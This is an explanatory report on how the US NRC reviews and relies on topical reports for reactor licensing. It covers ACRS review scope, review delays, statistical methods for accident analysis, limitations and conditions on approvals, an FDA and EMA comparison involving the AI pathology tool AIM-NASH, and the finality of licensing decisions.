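The effect on topical reports was visible a year later in the committee's decisions on five of them, which its executive director, Marissa Bailey (2026), reported in *July 2026 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Full Committee Meeting*. The committee chose to review one report on chromium-coated fuel tubes and another that extends a Westinghouse method for analyzing loss-of-coolant accidents to plants with two cooling loops. For a third, it asked only for a targeted review of whether the report's method could support analyses of the BWRX-300, a reactor in which water circulates without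 pumps. It declined to review a fourth, on how crushed fuel grids affect temperatures in a loss-of-coolant accident, and a fifth, on what work counts as preconstruction.

The choices look reasonable, but the memo gives little reasoning for them. For instance, it gives no reason why extending an existing method to more plants is novel when the effect of crushed grids is not. Using novelty as the test is also a problem more generally, because routine methods now get no second review, and an error in a routine method that thirty plants cite could do more damage than an error in a new one that a single plant cites.

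In November 2026 the NRC moved to write the committee's narrower role into its regulations. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reported that the rule would take effect on February 1, 2027, unless significant adverse comments arrived by December 17. Among other changes, the rule ends the requirement to send license renewals to the committee, though the Commission can still request a particular review. For topical reports, it mostly confirms the committee's existing practice. The NRC's announcement, reprinted in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), also mentions emerging safety issues and other matters where the committee's expertise would be most valuable. That wording may leave the committee some room to review a routine but widely used method.

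### Why reviews stall

Some reviews fail at the start because the sponsor submits a report that is still conceptual. The signs usually appear at the first meeting, when the sponsor can describe what its method will do but can't list the assumptions or produce the test data. A request for missing material after the completeness check is a later sign, and by then the sponsor has lost up to two months.

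Other reviews stall over the staff's questions. The NRC's instruction on fee caps lists examples of applicant failure, and although the caps don't cover vendors' reports, the same behavior would delay those too. An applicant may answer late or only in part, promise data that never arrive, or change its method or the technical basis of its application after the staff have begun, so that they have to repeat finished work. Careless marking of trade secrets can also count as a failure if sorting it out takes enough staff time.

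A second round of questions on the same subject is a warning. If meetings and audits don't resolve the problem, the staff can suspend or close the review. They can also approve the report with a limitation or condition that covers the unanswered question, though later applicants may then have to resolve it. The sponsor can withdraw the report at any point.

The third cause is a shortage of reviewers. In fiscal year 2025 the NRC lost 290 people and hired 117, while using about 2,813 full-time equivalents. For fiscal 2026 it expected the staff who work directly on reviews, inspections and similar tasks to fall from about 1,703 full-time equivalents to 1,582. Most of that drop came from resignations, including those under a federal program that encouraged employees to leave, and a smaller part came from a change in accounting. With fewer reviewers, the agency spreads its overhead over less billable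 work, which was the main reason its standard hourly rate rose from $318 to $337.

The numbers may understate the loss. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quoted NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell telling a congressional hearing that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". Experienced reviewers are especially important for new methods, because there may be no earlier approval to compare them with. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees.

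A sponsor can often recognize a staffing problem at the NRC by checking who has to act next. If the sponsor has answered every question and the NRC's next step has not changed for months, the delay is probably on the agency's side. Other signs are completeness checks that take longer than their 60 days and repeated schedule changes when no questions are outstanding.

### NuScale's reports

NuScale, which designs small reactors, has used topical reports heavily. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*, last updated on August 27, 2026, lists eleven approved reports connected with the company's US460 design. The approved version of the first, on how a building, the soil and water interact, came out in December 2020. The report on control room staffing followed in June 2021, and the one on the design of safety-related structures in March 2022.

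Five of the eleven reached that stage only between March 11 and May 16, 2025, in the same fiscal year that the NRC finished reviewing the design. They included the methods for analyzing loss-of-coolant accidents and most other accidents, both in their fifth revision. The staff probably reviewed these revisions alongside the design, so NuScale would have had little early certainty about them. It could still benefit later if other applications cite the same methods.

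One of NuScale's more general reports has taken much longer than the nominal two years. The company submitted its design for fuel storage racks on October 9, 2023. In late August 2026, more than 34 months later, the NRC still listed the report as under review. The agency's next step was to issue an advance version of its safety evaluation. The report had apparently got no further than Phase 5 of the LIC-500 process. A second report, a supplement on the reactor's protection system, had been waiting for the same step since February 25, 2025.

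The list doesn't include the reasons for either delay, the number of questions, or the hours spent. NuScale may have answered slowly or asked the staff to put other work first. But the NRC had to take the next step on both reports, and it finished reviewing the whole reactor design while the fuel rack report was still pending.

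## Approving an analysis method and setting its limits

When a computer code predicts fuel temperature after a cooling pipe breaks, the NRC's staff have to judge it by experiments that are smaller and simpler than the accident, because no utility will break a pipe in a working reactor to test the code. The staff then decide how far beyond those experiments they trust the code, and the limits they write into an approval mostly reflect that decision.

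### What the staff have to believe

The NRC's main guidance for companies that develop these methods is Regulatory Guide 1.203, *Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*. The NRC (2006) issued a companion section for its reviewers at the same time. Reviewers check a method the same way whether it comes in a topical report, a license amendment request or an application for design certification.

An accident-analysis method consists of the computer codes, data and assumptions that engineers use to calculate the course of an accident. Its developer first specifies the accident, the kind of plant, and the result that decides whether the plant passes. For a loss-of-coolant accident, one deciding result is the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives the criterion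 as a probability of at least 95 percent that this temperature does not exceed 1,200°C.

The developer then ranks the physical processes by how strongly they affect that temperature. After a large pipe breaks, much of the water flashes to steam, the pressure falls, and emergency pumps refill the vessel from the bottom. The rate at which steam carries heat away from the uncovered fuel ranks far above the heat lost through the wall of a distant pipe. The ranking determines which equations need the best evidence. If the developer leaves out an important process, the mistake is hard to catch later because nobody will test for that process.

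Experimenters can study one process at a time, for instance by heating a bundle of electric rods and cooling it with steam, or they can reproduce the whole accident in a small model of the reactor. Small models distort some effects; for example, a narrow vessel has more metal wall per liter of water than a wide one, so the wall heats the water more than it would in a reactor. The developer has to show that the code's accuracy in the small model carries over to the full-size plant.

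Close agreement with a test of the whole accident isn't enough, because two errors can cancel. A code might overestimate how well steam cools the fuel and also predict that the emergency water arrives later than it does. The peak temperature it calculates could match the experiment and still be badly wrong for a plant where steam does more of the cooling. Comparisons with tests of single processes help expose such errors.

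The last step is to estimate how uncertain the result is. The NRC also requires the developer to document the method, the identification of the accident scenario, the assessment of the code, the uncertainty analysis and the quality assurance program, and to provide a theory manual and a user manual. The user manual is important because two engineers using the same code can divide the same reactor into different numbers of calculation cells and get different temperatures.

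This is a lot of work for a small change to a method the staff have already approved, and industry representatives said so while the guide was still a draft. The staff responded with a graded approach, which lets a developer do less of the process when the change is minor. The NRC's advisory committee endorsed it in 2002.

The NRC staff have written out the argument they expect to see for one class of model, those that predict when steam will displace the liquid on a fuel rod's surface, after which the rod cools much less effectively. This framework is a generic safety case that draws on forty years of the staff's own reviews. A sponsor can use it to find the gaps in a report before the staff do. A regulator new to a subject couldn't write anything comparable, because it would have no past reviews to draw on.

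### Why 59 runs

Operators can show that their emergency cooling is adequate either by using a method that follows conservative rules fixed in the regulations or by calculating the accident realistically and accounting for the uncertainty. For the realistic calculation, the NRC requires a "high probability" that the plant would stay within the limits, and analysts usually aim for 95 percent.

A realistic calculation has many uncertain inputs, such as the reactor's power when the pipe breaks and the rate at which steam cools the fuel. The analyst gives each input a range and a probability distribution, draws a value for each at random, runs the code and records the peak temperature. The analyst wants a temperature that at least 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below, without making thousands of runs.

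The analyst doesn't know the true 95th percentile, T, but does know that any one random run has a 0.95 chance of coming out below it. The chance that two independent runs both come out below T is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. For n runs it is 0.95^n.

If every run comes out below T, the highest result is also below T, and an analyst who reports it as an upper bound has made a mistake. In every other case at least one run has reached T or gone above it, so the highest result is a valid bound. The chance of a valid bound is therefore

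1 − 0.95^n

With 58 runs this comes to 0.9490, just short of 95 percent. With 59 runs it comes to 0.9515. For any fraction p of cases to be covered and any confidence γ, the number of runs must satisfy

n ≥ ln(1 − γ) / ln(p)

Raising the confidence to 99 percent takes 90 runs. Covering 99 percent of cases at the original confidence takes 299.

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the idea behind the formula in 1941. The formula is convenient for nuclear analysts because the number of uncertain inputs doesn't appear in it, so a code with fifty needs the same 59 runs as a code with five. Analysts also don't need to know the shape of the temperature distribution.

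The disadvantage is that the highest of 59 results usually lies well above the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested this on a standard normal distribution, where the true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The formula gave 2.313. If a plant's calculated temperatures averaged 900°C with a standard deviation of 60°C, the true 95th percentile would be about 999°C, but the analyst would typically report about 1,039°C. That 40°C overestimate is harmless when the limit is 1,200°C, but it might force a plant running close to its limit to reduce power.

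More runs can reduce the excess. The second-highest result is a valid bound if at least two runs give temperatures above T. The chance that fewer than two do is 0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1), which first drops below 0.05 at 93 runs. An analyst who makes 93 runs can therefore report the second-highest temperature instead of the highest, with the same confidence.

Loss-of-coolant analyses also must bound more than one result. A patent, *Sequential embedding statistical analysis for multidimensional tolerance limits*, describes three: the peak cladding temperature, the worst oxidation at any spot and the oxidation across the whole core. It traces the method for bounding them together to Abraham Wald in 1943, and to Guba, Makai and Pál, who adapted Wald's work for nuclear safety in 2003. With three results, the method requires 124 runs. If an analyst only has to show that the plant meets all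 three limits, without stating a bound for each, 59 runs are still enough, provided that every run meets all three. The original argument then applies because each run counts as a single pass or fail.

### What the calculation assumes

The 95 percent confidence holds only if the analyst draws the inputs at random and independently, and decides on the number of runs beforehand. An analyst who disliked the result could make 59 more runs, then another 59, and report the lowest of the three maximums. The chance that at least one of the three maximums is below the 95th percentile is 1 − 0.9515^3, or about 14 percent, so the confidence would be about 86 percent. Leaving out runs in which the code crashed is also risky, because severe conditions may have caused the crashes.

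The formula's result is also valid only if the input distributions are correct. If the analyst assumes that a valve always opens within two seconds, but real valves sometimes take five, none of the 59 runs will include a five-second opening.

Above all, the code has to represent the reactor. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a conference paper that tests this approach on a large set of loss-of-coolant results, describes the code as a surrogate for the real system. If one of the code's equations underestimated temperatures by 100°C at high pressure, all 59 runs would contain the same error, and the analyst would still report 95 percent confidence, however many runs were added. The staff can protect against this only by comparing the code with experiments and restricting its use to conditions the experiments support.

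### Limitations and conditions

The NRC's LIC-500 separates two kinds of restriction. A limitation describes where the report applies. For example, the staff might approve a model only between two stated pressures, even if the company that submitted it considers it valid at all pressures. A condition is something more that an applicant must supply or do before citing the report, such as providing plant-specific data showing that the plant meets the acceptance criteria. The staff must write both clearly enough that an applicant knows what to submit and a reviewer can check it quickly.

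The requirement to list limitations and conditions in the safety evaluation dates from October 2002, when the NRC revised LIC-500 two months after first issuing it.

The two kinds of restriction prevent different mistakes. A pressure limit stops an engineer from using equations at pressures where nobody has tested them. A limit to one type of reactor stops the engineer from applying the method to a design in which some other process controls the temperature. A condition requiring plant data identifies any plant whose pumps or pipes differ from the typical values in the report. For a method that relies on 59 runs, the staff could also require each applicant to fix the number of runs and the starting point of the random number generator in advance, which would prevent the repeated batches described above.

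Sponsors sometimes seek to widen a limit after approval, which requires a new submission and another review. The NRC's list of approved NuScale reports includes a supplement that extends the range of a formula for critical heat flux, the level of heating at which a fuel rod loses effective cooling. The approved version came out in April 2023. Another supplement, from November 2022, concerned whether methods from the fuel manufacturer Framatome applied to NuScale's reactor. The Westinghouse report on plants with two cooling loops is a similar case.

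### The dispute over limits

In a handout for a January 8, 2009, meeting with the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, complained that safety evaluations often contained unexpected limitations and conditions. These could reduce the number of plants able to use a report or add work for each plant, and the sponsor might not learn of them until the staff issued the draft evaluation. In some cases, NEI wrote, nobody could use the report at all.

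NEI listed seven reports and judged that the restrictions had no impact on two, a moderate impact on three and a significant impact on two. Two of the seven concerned requests for more time to repair the valves that seal the containment building. NEI rated one of these as unaffected and the other as significantly affected, so a report's subject evidently didn't determine how badly restrictions would affect it. The ratings are weak evidence of how common the problem was, because NEI chose the examples itself and gave no figures for lost plants or extra hours.

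The handout is more useful on causes and fairly even-handed about them. It acknowledges the staff's view that some reports couldn't justify all the uses their authors wanted. It also blames authors who hadn't explained how widely they meant a report to apply, or who couldn't or wouldn't pay for further justification. On the NRC's side, it cites late warnings and reviewers who were reluctant to extend a review because the agency measured them against a target of two or three years.

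NEI proposed telling reviewers to approve as much of the requested scope as the evidence justified, and to let the sponsor supply more evidence before imposing a restriction. The NRC's current policy against unnecessary restrictions is close to what NEI wanted.

The break-even formula from earlier gives a rough test of NEI's complaint. A limitation raises q, the share of uses outside the scope, and a condition raises v, the hours needed to check each citation. If 20 plants want to use a method and a limitation excludes five of them, reviewing the subject separately for those five will take 10,000 hours, using the earlier figure of 2,000 hours per application. Adding 1,000 hours to the generic review to remove the limitation would be well worth it. A condition that adds 50 hours to each of 20 citations adds 1,000 hours in total, so it would be worth removing only if that took less than 1,000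 hours.

So NEI was right that a restriction can cost far more than the review time it saves, particularly if the staff impose it because time is running out. But the calculation leaves out two points in the staff's favor. Removing a limit may require new experiments, which can cost the sponsor much more than the review. And an approval that is too wide can put a wrong temperature into the safety analysis of every plant that cites it. If the sponsor has no high-pressure tests, a pressure limit doesn't exclude anything the sponsor had shown to be safe.

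The dispute is most likely to recur over deadlines. The 18-month milestone that now applies to some topical reports could again give reviewers a reason to write a restriction instead of waiting for an answer.

### Context of use in drug trials

Medicines regulators approve measuring tools in a similar way. A company testing a drug needs to measure whether patients are improving, using a tool such as a blood test or a doctor's score of a scan. Regulators can "qualify" such a tool once for a stated context of use, which specifies what the tool measures, in which trials and for what decision.

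The developer of a tool first submits a proposal to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the agency accepts it, the agency and the developer agree on a plan for the data needed to support the specific context of use, as the FDA explained when it accepted a proposal for another liver test. Once the agency qualifies a tool, any drug developer can use it within that context, Reuters reported.

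AIM-NASH is the first AI-based tool that the European and US regulators have qualified. The Boston company PathAI developed it for trials of drugs against MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. PathAI now calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist.

In these trials, pathologists examine slices of liver under a microscope and grade four features: fat, inflammation, ballooning (a swelling of damaged liver cells) and scarring. The grades determine who can join a trial and often whether the drug is judged to have worked. Pathologists frequently disagree, so two commonly read each sample and a third breaks ties.

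AIM-NASH marks the features on a digital image of the slide and proposes a grade for each, which a pathologist then reviews. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), PathAI trained the software on 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. PathAI locked the software before the validation studies began so that trials would use the same version it had tested.

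### How PathAI tested the tool

The main study covered 1,501 cases from three drug trials. Panels of expert pathologists, each with two readers and a tiebreaker, graded every case to provide a reference. Eight other pathologists read the slides without the software, with at least three readings per case. Another six read them with it, with one reading per case. PathAI compared how closely each group agreed with the panels.

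It measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A two-grade difference counts as twice as much disagreement as a one-grade difference. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. PathAI had to show that assisted readers scored at most 0.1 worse than unassisted ones, even at the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

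| Feature | Assisted readers against panel | Unassisted readers against panel | Difference (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Scarring | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

The software passed for all four features. It clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, the two that pathologists find hardest, and made almost no difference to the other two. Readers who used it still agreed only moderately with the panels on inflammation.

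Another study tested whether the software graded the same slide consistently. When technicians scanned the same slide on three different days with one scanner, the software's grades agreed 93 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the feature. When three sites each scanned the same slide with their own scanner of the same model, agreement was 85 to 91 percent. PathAI had aimed to show that agreement across sites was above 85 percent, but could do so with statistical confidence only for ballooning. Pathologists reading the same cases agreed with one another only 45 to 70 percent of the time.

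The European Medicines Agency's approval limits the software to one scanner model, the Aperio AT2. The test results support this limit, although a laboratory with different equipment might see it as the kind of restriction that NEI complained about. Agreement was lower across three machines of the same model than on one machine, and PathAI itself listed unfamiliar scanners among the software's limitations. The agency had no good basis for assuming that the software would perform as well on another model.

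The agency did not narrow the context of use because of some other gaps in the evidence. Under 1 percent of the cases in the main study had no inflammation, and under 1 percent had no scarring, so the study gave little evidence about healthier livers. The agency accepted PathAI's argument that trials mostly enroll sicker patients, but noted that this didn't fully hold for screening, when doctors also examine people whom the trial will turn away. PathAI agreed to monitor how well the software grades cases with no inflammation or no scarring, and to report the results when a company applies to sell a drug tested with the tool. All the validation data came from the United States, and the agency only recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future study.

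The approval covers only the locked version. A major change, such as a substantial amount of new training data, might require a new qualification. Europe had no procedure for amending a qualification, so drug companies had to document even minor changes in their marketing applications.

### One tool, two contexts of use

The European Medicines Agency approved AIM-NASH to help a single central pathologist do the work of the usual panel. The pathologist accepts or rejects each of the software's grades. The FDA allowed a narrower use. According to *FDA Qualifies First AI Drug Development Tool*, a trade news report, trials should add the software to the existing reading process without replacing any pathologist or the tiebreaker.

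The FDA's position follows more closely from the main study. The FDA (2025) said it relied on studies in which assisted readers agreed with the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. This supports trusting an assisted reader as much as one pathologist, but the European context of use replaces three pathologists with one assisted reader. The European agency saw this problem and asked for a comparison with a consensus of several readers. In that comparison, assisted readers did slightly worse than a second consensus group but stayed within the 0.1 margin. The agency found this reassuring, although the analysis was exploratory and was added during the review.

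The European workflow also has a weakness that the approval leaves drug companies to deal with. A pathologist who differs from the software by one grade still accepts its score, and the slide goes to a second pathologist only if they differ by two grades. Ballooning has only three grades, so a one-grade difference is large. The agency advised companies to check whether a drug's measured effect changes when humans, rather than the software, grade the disputed slides.

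The FDA's restriction is reasonable given the evidence, but it loses some of the benefit that the software could offer. A trial that keeps all its pathologists may get more consistent grades, but it saves little of their time. NEI described a similar loss of benefit with topical reports.

Neither approval was quick. PathAI sent its submission to the European agency in June 2023, two years after receiving advice on its plans. The agency's committee adopted the opinion about 20 months later, on February 27, 2025, which is close to the nominal two years for a standard NRC review. Reuters reported the decision on March 20 in *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease*. In the United States, PathAI submitted its first letter of intent on April 30, 2020, and the FDA qualified the tool more than five and a half years later, on December 8, 2025. Some of that time went into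 PathAI's own studies, so the FDA's review was shorter.

The need for a measurement can change over a period that long. The FDA has accepted the proposal for the other liver test, a first step toward qualification. That test is non-invasive and could replace biopsies in MASH trials. If it does, drug companies will have much less use for a tool that grades biopsies.

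## Using an approved report in a license application

Suppose a utility wants to switch to a new fuel, and the fuel's vendor has an approved topical report on its method for analyzing loss-of-coolant accidents. The utility can cite the report in its application, but it also has to show that the approval covers its reactor, supply whatever the approval requires, and then do the analysis for its own plant.

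### What the applicant has to show

The utility should cite the approved version, marked "-A". An earlier draft might contain an equation that the NRC staff later made the vendor change, so the utility would be relying on an equation the staff had not accepted. The NRC lets applicants cite another version only case by case, when the staff find it in the public interest.

The utility then answers each limitation and condition. The table shows how this might look for an invented report and plant.

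| Restriction in the approval | The plant | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation: three or four cooling loops | Four loops | States the number and cites the plant's design documents |
| Limitation: no more than 3,500 megawatts of heat | 3,600 megawatts | Justifies the higher power in full, or stays at 3,500 |
| Condition: supply measured flow from the emergency pumps | Results from the last pump test | Submits the results and uses them in the calculation |
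| Condition: fix the number of computer runs in advance | 59 runs | Records the number before starting |

This plant exceeds the power limit by 100 megawatts. For any use outside the staff's limits, the NRC requires a full independent analysis showing that the use satisfies NRC regulations and is appropriately conservative. The utility might struggle to write one alone, because the vendor owns the code and may keep the test data secret. The utility could instead run the reactor at lower power or ask the vendor to submit a supplement that raises the limit.

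A plant that meets every restriction still needs its own calculation, using its own pipe sizes, pump flows and fuel loading. The utility also has to analyze everything the topical report doesn't cover.

An applicant who combines two approved reports has to look for conflicts between them, because the approvals may not include warnings about them. For example, after a pipe breaks, steam raises the pressure inside the containment building, and higher pressure helps the emergency water reach the fuel. A cautious fuel analysis therefore assumes a low containment pressure, while a cautious analysis of the building's strength assumes a high one. Even if both methods are sound and approved, an engineer who used the high pressure from the building analysis in the fuel analysis would calculate temperatures that were too low.

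### What the reviewer checks

The reviewer compares the application with the limitations and conditions and examines the plant data behind each answer. The NRC promises applicants for new reactors that its staff won't review the subject again if the application meets all of the limitations and conditions. If an applicant misses one, the staff might examine only that one, which would be sensible. But the promise as written doesn't prevent a wider review, which could be expensive for the applicant.

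The NRC describes the check somewhat differently for plants that already have licenses. The staff verify that the report's conclusions are both "valid and applicable" to the request. Because the check covers validity as well as applicability, a reviewer could ask whether a new experiment had cast doubt on the code, in addition to whether the plant was within the power limit. Checking validity is good for safety, but it gives the licensee a little less certainty than the promise to new applicants suggests.

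A licensee may also cite a report before the staff have approved it, and the staff then have three options:

- They can review the relevant parts for that plant alone. The licensee gets its answer, but another plant may need the same review later.
- They can wait until they have approved the report. This avoids duplicate work, though a utility that has scheduled a refueling shutdown around the new fuel may not be able to wait.
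- They can reject the request, if reviewing the unapproved material would take far longer than the schedule allows.

A new reactor can't get its license until the NRC has approved every report cited in the application, so a vendor's report with no deadline of its own can delay the license. If the review of one report took as long as that of NuScale's fuel rack design, which was still pending after 34 months, the applicant could finish the rest of its review and still have no license.

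### How binding each approval is

Even if the staff accept the application, people living near the plant or a state government can object and ask for a hearing before a licensing board, a panel of administrative judges within the NRC. Suppose a neighbor argues that the fuel code underestimates temperatures. Whether the board can consider the argument depends on the finality of the report's approval, meaning the degree to which the NRC's staff, the Commission and the boards are barred from reopening it.

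Approval of a topical report is the least final. The staff say they won't repeat their review, but their approval doesn't bind the Commission or a board. If the neighbor can support the objection well enough to get a hearing, the board can weigh the evidence for itself, including the staff's safety evaluation.

The staff also issue standard design approvals for whole plant designs. Section 52.145 of the NRC's regulations requires the staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to rely on such an approval in later applications, unless significant new information substantially affects the earlier finding or there is other good cause. The section does not limit the authority of the Commission or the boards, so the neighbor could still dispute the code.

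Design certification is the most final approval because the Commission issues it as a regulation, after inviting public comment. Section 52.63 requires the Commission to treat the issues settled in the certification as resolved when it licenses a plant of that design. A board generally can't hear a challenge to a regulation in a case about one plant, so the neighbor would need the Commission to waive the rule because of special circumstances. The Commission can change the certification only through another rulemaking and on listed grounds, such as correcting a material error or ensuring adequate protection of the public.

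| | Topical report | Standard design approval | Design certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | NRC staff | NRC staff | The Commission, by rule |
| Does it bind the staff? | By policy, if the application meets every restriction | By regulation, with exceptions for new information and good cause | Yes |
| Does it bind the Commission? | No | No | Yes, until it changes the rule |
| Does it bind a hearing board? | No | No | Yes, unless the Commission grants a waiver |

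Certification is slow because it requires rulemaking. The staff finished their safety evaluation of NuScale's original design in August 2020, but the certification did not take effect until February 2023. The NRC created the procedure in 1989, in regulations meant to settle safety and environmental issues early, and had certified four designs by August 2007 (NRC, 2007). It would be too slow for the steady flow of fuel codes and component designs that topical reports cover.

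The difference in finality matters less to most sponsors than it might seem from the table, because the staff do nearly all the technical review and a board examines a topical report only if someone raises a sufficiently supported objection. A utility planning a whole plant has more reason to want a certified design, because a hearing about the design could put billions of dollars at risk.

New rules for contested hearings give applicants another reason to want finality. The NRC published the rules in November 2026, and they apply to proceedings announced from December 3. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that most reactor applications go on a standard track, usually with an 18-month schedule, while those that cite a certified design can go on a faster one. The fastest track includes applications that need no individual environmental study and cite an approval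 with finality. Citing a topical report probably doesn't get an applicant a faster hearing, because the report lacks finality on design matters.

### When the staff change their position

The NRC staff may accept a utility's method and later change their position. If a new or changed rule or staff position requires a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures, or to a design approval, the NRC calls this backfitting. Section 50.109 of its regulations normally allows backfitting only if the change would substantially increase protection of the public and the increase would justify the cost. The NRC doesn't have to meet that test if the change is needed for adequate protection or to make the plant comply with existing requirements.

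A topical report is most secure after a plant has used it to get a license. Suppose the staff decide that a code they approved ten years ago should use a more cautious equation. To impose it on a plant whose license already relies on the old one, they would generally have to pass the backfitting test or show that an exception applies. An exception could be more likely to apply if the code contained an actual error. A company still waiting for its first license has much less protection, because the backfitting rule mostly doesn't cover applicants. The staff could ask it to use the new equation or explain why the old one is good enough.

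These protections may change soon. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization* describes a 553-page proposal of July 1, 2026, to rewrite core parts of the licensing regulations, including those on design certification. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the Commission hoped to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Reactors that another agency has authorized

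In October 2026 the NRC applied the idea that a question should be settled only once to reactors that another federal agency has already authorized. The Department of Energy and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) can authorize demonstration reactors without an NRC license. A developer might later want to sell the same design to a commercial utility, which would need an NRC license.

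Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense had tested and shown to work safely. The NRC's review was to cover only new risks from commercial use, not those the department had already addressed. In the NRC's April announcement of the proposed rule, Jeremy Bowen, director of its Office of Advanced Reactors, said "we're going to build on that work, not repeat it".

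Under the NRC's existing rules, developers of novel reactors could show that their safety features work either through a combination of analysis, test programs and experience or by testing a prototype. The NRC (2026) proposed letting them cite a department's authorization, together with successful testing of the design, as a third option. Applicants would have to identify how the authorization satisfied NRC regulations and address any changes in the design, its function, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind the earlier safety review.

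The NRC's final version keeps most of that. Like the proposal, it also requires applicants under Part 53, the agency's newer licensing framework, to consider how the plant's parts affect one another and the full range of conditions in which safety features must work. This partly addresses Leveson's objection that safety is a property of the whole system. For example, a cooling system that worked in an isolated demonstration reactor might behave differently when connected to a commercial turbine or a second reactor.

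### Why critics feared for the NRC's independence

The proposal drew 136 comments, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called ordinary licensing slow and expensive, FedScoop reported. Skeptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and energy agencies from Oregon and New York State.

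Critics worried that the departments accept different levels of risk and use different containment practices than civilian plants do. They also feared that classified data could keep evidence from independent civilian oversight, and that safety standards might fall. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC took over regulation, and development of the technology eventually went to the Department of Energy. If the NRC simply accepted the department's conclusions, it would partly undo that separation.

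The NRC replied that the rule did not delegate NRC decisions to any other agency or let the NRC skip an independent review. It also revised the text and added a subsection to make clear that applicants must still meet every applicable requirement. The proposal had listed a department's authorization and testing beside the two existing methods, as though they were an alternative to those methods. The final rule puts the option in a separate subsection, which lets an applicant use information from an authorization to show what the existing rule requires it to show. The NRC also added examples of information that could support an application.

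The NRC softened its account of the president's order. In April it wrote that the order "requires" the faster route and that reviews "shall" concentrate on new risks. By October it wrote that the order "contemplates" the route and that reviews "should" concentrate on new risks. The NRC probably made the change because a reviewer can't independently examine a risk without revisiting it to some degree.

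How thoroughly reviewers revisit those risks will depend more on practice than on the rule's text. *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (The National Law Review, 2026) summarized draft NRC guidance that would let the staff adjust the "focus and depth" of their review for features that a department had examined. Applicants would still submit a complete application. The draft advised developers to plan for NRC licensing before or during the department's review, so that they could use the same analyses for both. It didn't specify exactly how the staff should weigh the earlier findings.

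Rondon (2026) objected in *Comment on FR Doc # 2026-07566* that the draft gave the staff no method, evidence threshold or criteria for evaluating a department's information. This is a strong criticism, because two reviewers with the same authorization could reasonably choose very different depths of review, and an applicant couldn't predict which it would get. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Public Comments* supported the faster route but warned that "efficiency alone is not sufficient".

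The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that the NRC issued the final guidance on November 23 after receiving 56 comments on the draft. Its stated purpose is still to give applicants a "roadmap" to the requirements, and its use is voluntary. The rule takes effect on November 25, according to *Up & Atom*, a blog by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

A topical report is more useful to a later reviewer than a department's authorization of a demonstration reactor, because NRC staff have already judged the report against NRC regulations. The department authorizes a particular reactor for its own purposes, so the applicant must later work out which findings apply to NRC requirements, and to what extent, and the NRC must check the applicant's answer.

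### When two plants are less alike than expected

A uranium enrichment project shows how a review based on similarity can slip. In 2026, the French nuclear fuel company Orano applied to build Project Ike, an enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The NRC agreed to an expedited review partly because the plant resembled Eagle Rock, an enrichment plant that Orano's predecessor had planned in Idaho but never built. When the NRC accepted the application on May 21, it aimed to finish the review by April 30, 2027.

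By November the estimate had moved to June 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026), which drew on a report by the trade publication ANS Nuclear Newswire. The NRC had expected a detailed comparison of the two plants from Orano but hadn't received it, and its own review suggested that the plants had less in common than it had thought. It also wanted more information on structural design, water hazards, and fire and chemical safety. Orano had answered only about half of the NRC's questions before asking for more time.

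Under the new target, the review would still take about 13 months, compared with the 18 to 20 months typical of such reviews before the recent overhaul. The delay therefore shows the danger of setting a schedule before anyone has done the comparison, not that reviewing by comparison has failed. Topical reports reduce this problem because the staff have already written down the features that matter, and an applicant can check its plant against them before applying.

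### Settling environmental questions in advance

The National Environmental Policy Act also requires the NRC to study a new reactor's effects on its surroundings, such as water use, noise and harm to wildlife. Many of these effects are small for any plant below a certain size on a suitable site. In April 2026 the NRC added generic findings on them to its regulations through its *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* (2026).

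The statement covers 119 environmental issues and settles 100 of them generically for projects that stay within stated bounds. These bounds describe the plant or the site and don't depend on the reactor technology. For example, one finding might be that noise has little effect if the level at the site boundary stays below a certain value. An applicant would show that its plant's noise stays below that value, and the staff would adopt the finding unless they had significant new information. If the plant were too loud, the staff would analyze its noise and could still use the generic findings on the other issues.

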